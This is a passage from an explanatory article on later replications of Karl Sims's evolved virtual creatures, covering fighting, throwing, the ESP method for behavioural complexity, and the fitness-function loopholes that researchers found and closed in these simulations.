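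This rule would have strongly rewarded toppling. The tip of a 4-metre pole falling about its foot lands at almost 11 metres per second, while the tip of a 1-metre arm turning at the motor's top speed moves at only 4 metres per second. Miconi dropped the sloping plane and instead made both creatures immune to damage for the first tenth of the fight, so falling on an opponent at the start earned nothing.

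Unlike Sims's settling phase, the immune period left the effectors on, so a creature could in principle have balanced until the period ended and then fallen. Miconi reports no such case, and a fighter that struck repeatedly would have gained more because damage added up over the whole fight.

Many of the fighters used their weight to anchor one end of the body and rotated an arm around it, hitting anything within reach. Others had several flailing limbs, and a few rammed their opponents repeatedly. The fighters made little use of their sensors because the fights began with the creatures almost touching.

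### Walkers and catapults

Nicolas Chaumont, Richard Egli and Christoph Adami built another version at about the same time, also on the Open Dynamics Engine. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, they report that it reproduced many of the ways Sims's creatures moved on land, including crawling, four-legged walking and caterpillar-like motion. They limited each hinge to one degree of freedom to keep the simulation stable. According to Miconi, they still had to adjust the simulation and the fitness function extensively because of inaccuracies in the engine.

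Chaumont's team bred no swimmers, and explained that the engine does not simulate fluids. But Sims had simulated water with a simple drag force, and Krčah bred swimmers with the same engine. The team chose not to add water, so the lack of swimmers is not evidence about whether its search could have found them.

The team's new task was throwing. Each creature had a detachable block at the end of an arm, and its score was the final distance between that block and the centre of gravity of the rest of its body. A timer released the block if the controller had not already done so.

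Measuring from the body seems to leave a loophole, because a creature could drop the block and walk away from it. Chaumont and colleagues do not report this. To save computing time, they could end a test once the block came to rest, which would also have left a creature that dropped its block little time to walk.

Creatures batted the block, kicked it, flung it like a discus and levered it with their weight. One "acrobat" began upside down, standing on the block it was meant to throw. It jerked forward into a somersault and let go when the block was at its highest point. In Sims's walking trials, somersaults had let tall creatures score without a gait. Here a similar movement was a fair solution because it sent the block a long way, which was the task.

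A second experiment rewarded both distance and aim. The creatures evolved to throw the block towards a fixed target about 20 body lengths away, although they had no sensor to detect the target. But the block came to rest far from the target, because distance still earned points. Chaumont and Adami later turned to evolving creatures that search for food, in *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011).

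### Counting behaviours

By the 2010s, researchers had evolved flying creatures, soft-bodied ones and robots that could be printed and assembled. Most of these creatures still did only one thing. Nineteen years after Sims's papers, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen pointed out in *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures* that behaviour had not clearly become more complex.

In *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015), Lessin, Fussell and colleagues define behavioural complexity as the number of distinguishable behaviours in a creature's repertoire, so a creature that can only walk forward scores one. They credit Sims's light-following creatures with perhaps five, a level that others had matched but never clearly passed.

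Their own method, built on Nvidia's PhysX engine, raised the number to ten by splitting the job into stages. It has three parts:

- The *syllabus* is a list of skills, chosen by a person, that the creature learns in order. Each has its own fitness function.
- *Encapsulation* locks the circuit for a finished skill and gives it a single control signal between 0 and 1. The program multiplies every output of the circuit by this signal, so a later skill can switch the whole thing on or off as if it were one muscle.
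- *Pandemonium* settles conflicts. When two incompatible skills are active, such as turning left and turning right, the more active one takes full control and the program silences the other.

The first five skills were moving forward, turning left, turning right, turning to face a light and moving to the light. The next five were striking the ground, attacking the light, turning away from it, retreating, and choosing between attack and retreat. Once a creature could turn both ways, it learned to face a light quickly and reliably, because it only had to decide which turn to use.

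The claim that the repertoire doubled depends on how one counts behaviours. Turning left and turning right count separately because they were separate steps in the syllabus. The behaviour of Sims's light-followers was not divided this way, and some steered just by changing the angle of their paddles, which an observer could count as one behaviour or several. The final creature clearly does more than his did, since it reacts in opposite ways to two kinds of target, but it is much less certain that it does twice as much.

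Human guidance also complicates the comparison. A person wrote the syllabus and could choose among the high scorers after each stage, and so could have rejected a creature that had cheated. Sims chose which creatures to show after a run ended, but his runs went from random genotypes to light-followers without intermediate lessons.

### A loophole in fight or flight

The last skill also had a scoring loophole. A creature had to attack a single disc and flee from a spinning stack of three, with the target placed in several directions. Lessin and colleagues found that creatures settled on one fixed reaction for each direction, regardless of the type of target.

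Under a plain average, a fixed reaction that is perfect for one type of target and useless for the other earns half marks. The team changed the score to:

score = (*f*⁺ + 2*n* × *f*⁻) ÷ (2*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of directions. The creature has two results for each direction; *f*⁺ is the average of the better ones and *f*⁻ is the average of the worse ones. With four directions, the fixed reaction now scores 0.11, and a creature that learns to tell the targets apart in one direction scores 0.33. Under the plain average, the same improvement would have raised the score only from 0.5 to 0.625. The new formula rewarded this first step towards the intended behaviour far more, and creatures then learned to distinguish the targets.

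The forward-movement score also accounted for wasted energy, which Sims had left for later. Lessin and colleagues sorted creatures into bands by speed and ranked those within each band by efficiency. If each band is half a metre per second wide, an efficient creature moving at 1.0 metres per second beats a wasteful one at 1.2, but a wasteful one at 1.5 beats them both. Frantic twitching would therefore lose to a calmer gait of similar speed, but it would still win if an error in the physics made it fast enough to reach a higher band.

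The first version of the method fixed a creature's skeleton after it had learned to move forward. The second let the skeleton keep changing and retested the old skills to make sure the creature had not lost them. In a task that rewarded reaching high, a snake-like creature with a fixed skeleton scored at most 0.174. Once its body could change, it grew an extra segment and scored 0.267. Other creatures jumped, or tipped over to swing a limb upward. Tipping over was a legitimate solution in this task, whereas Krčah's upside-down poles, which had raised one end in much the same way, were supposed to jump.

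### Which results came back

| System | Physics engine | Sims's tasks reported | Other tasks | Unintended behaviour or physics trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Massey | MathEngine | Swimming, walking | None | One-push swimmers, unfolding bodies, explosions |
| Krčah | Open Dynamics Engine | Swimming, walking, jumping, light-following | Getting around a barrier | Static towers, upside-down poles |
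| Miconi, with Channon | Open Dynamics Engine | Walking, cube contest | Fighting | Sensor hijacking, unstable physics before tuning |
| Chaumont and colleagues | Open Dynamics Engine | Walking | Throwing | Simulator inaccuracies |
| Lessin and colleagues | PhysX | Walking, light-following | Striking, reaching, fight or flight | Fixed reactions to both targets |

None of these systems covered all of Sims's tasks alone, but together they did. Most of the gaps are tasks that a team did not report trying. Clear failures of the search, such as the one walking run in which Miconi and Channon never got a useful gait, are rarer.

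The later systems also offered little opportunity for two of the original exploits. Miconi, Chaumont and Lessin report no swimming, so their results could not have included a twitching swimmer. Lessin's reaching task rewarded height in a modern physics engine, and some creatures jumped as high as they could, but the team reports none that used a collision error to launch itself.

Adam Stanton, supervised by Channon at Keele, gave every creature a fixed body and evolved only its controller, so the creatures could not evolve to be taller in order to fall further. The tasks in *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation in 3D* (Stanton, 2017) included crossing a river and moving objects. Stanton found that creatures trained on steadily harder tasks could lose what they had learned on the easier ones, and that returning repeatedly to the whole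 range of difficulty worked better than moving straight from easy to hard.
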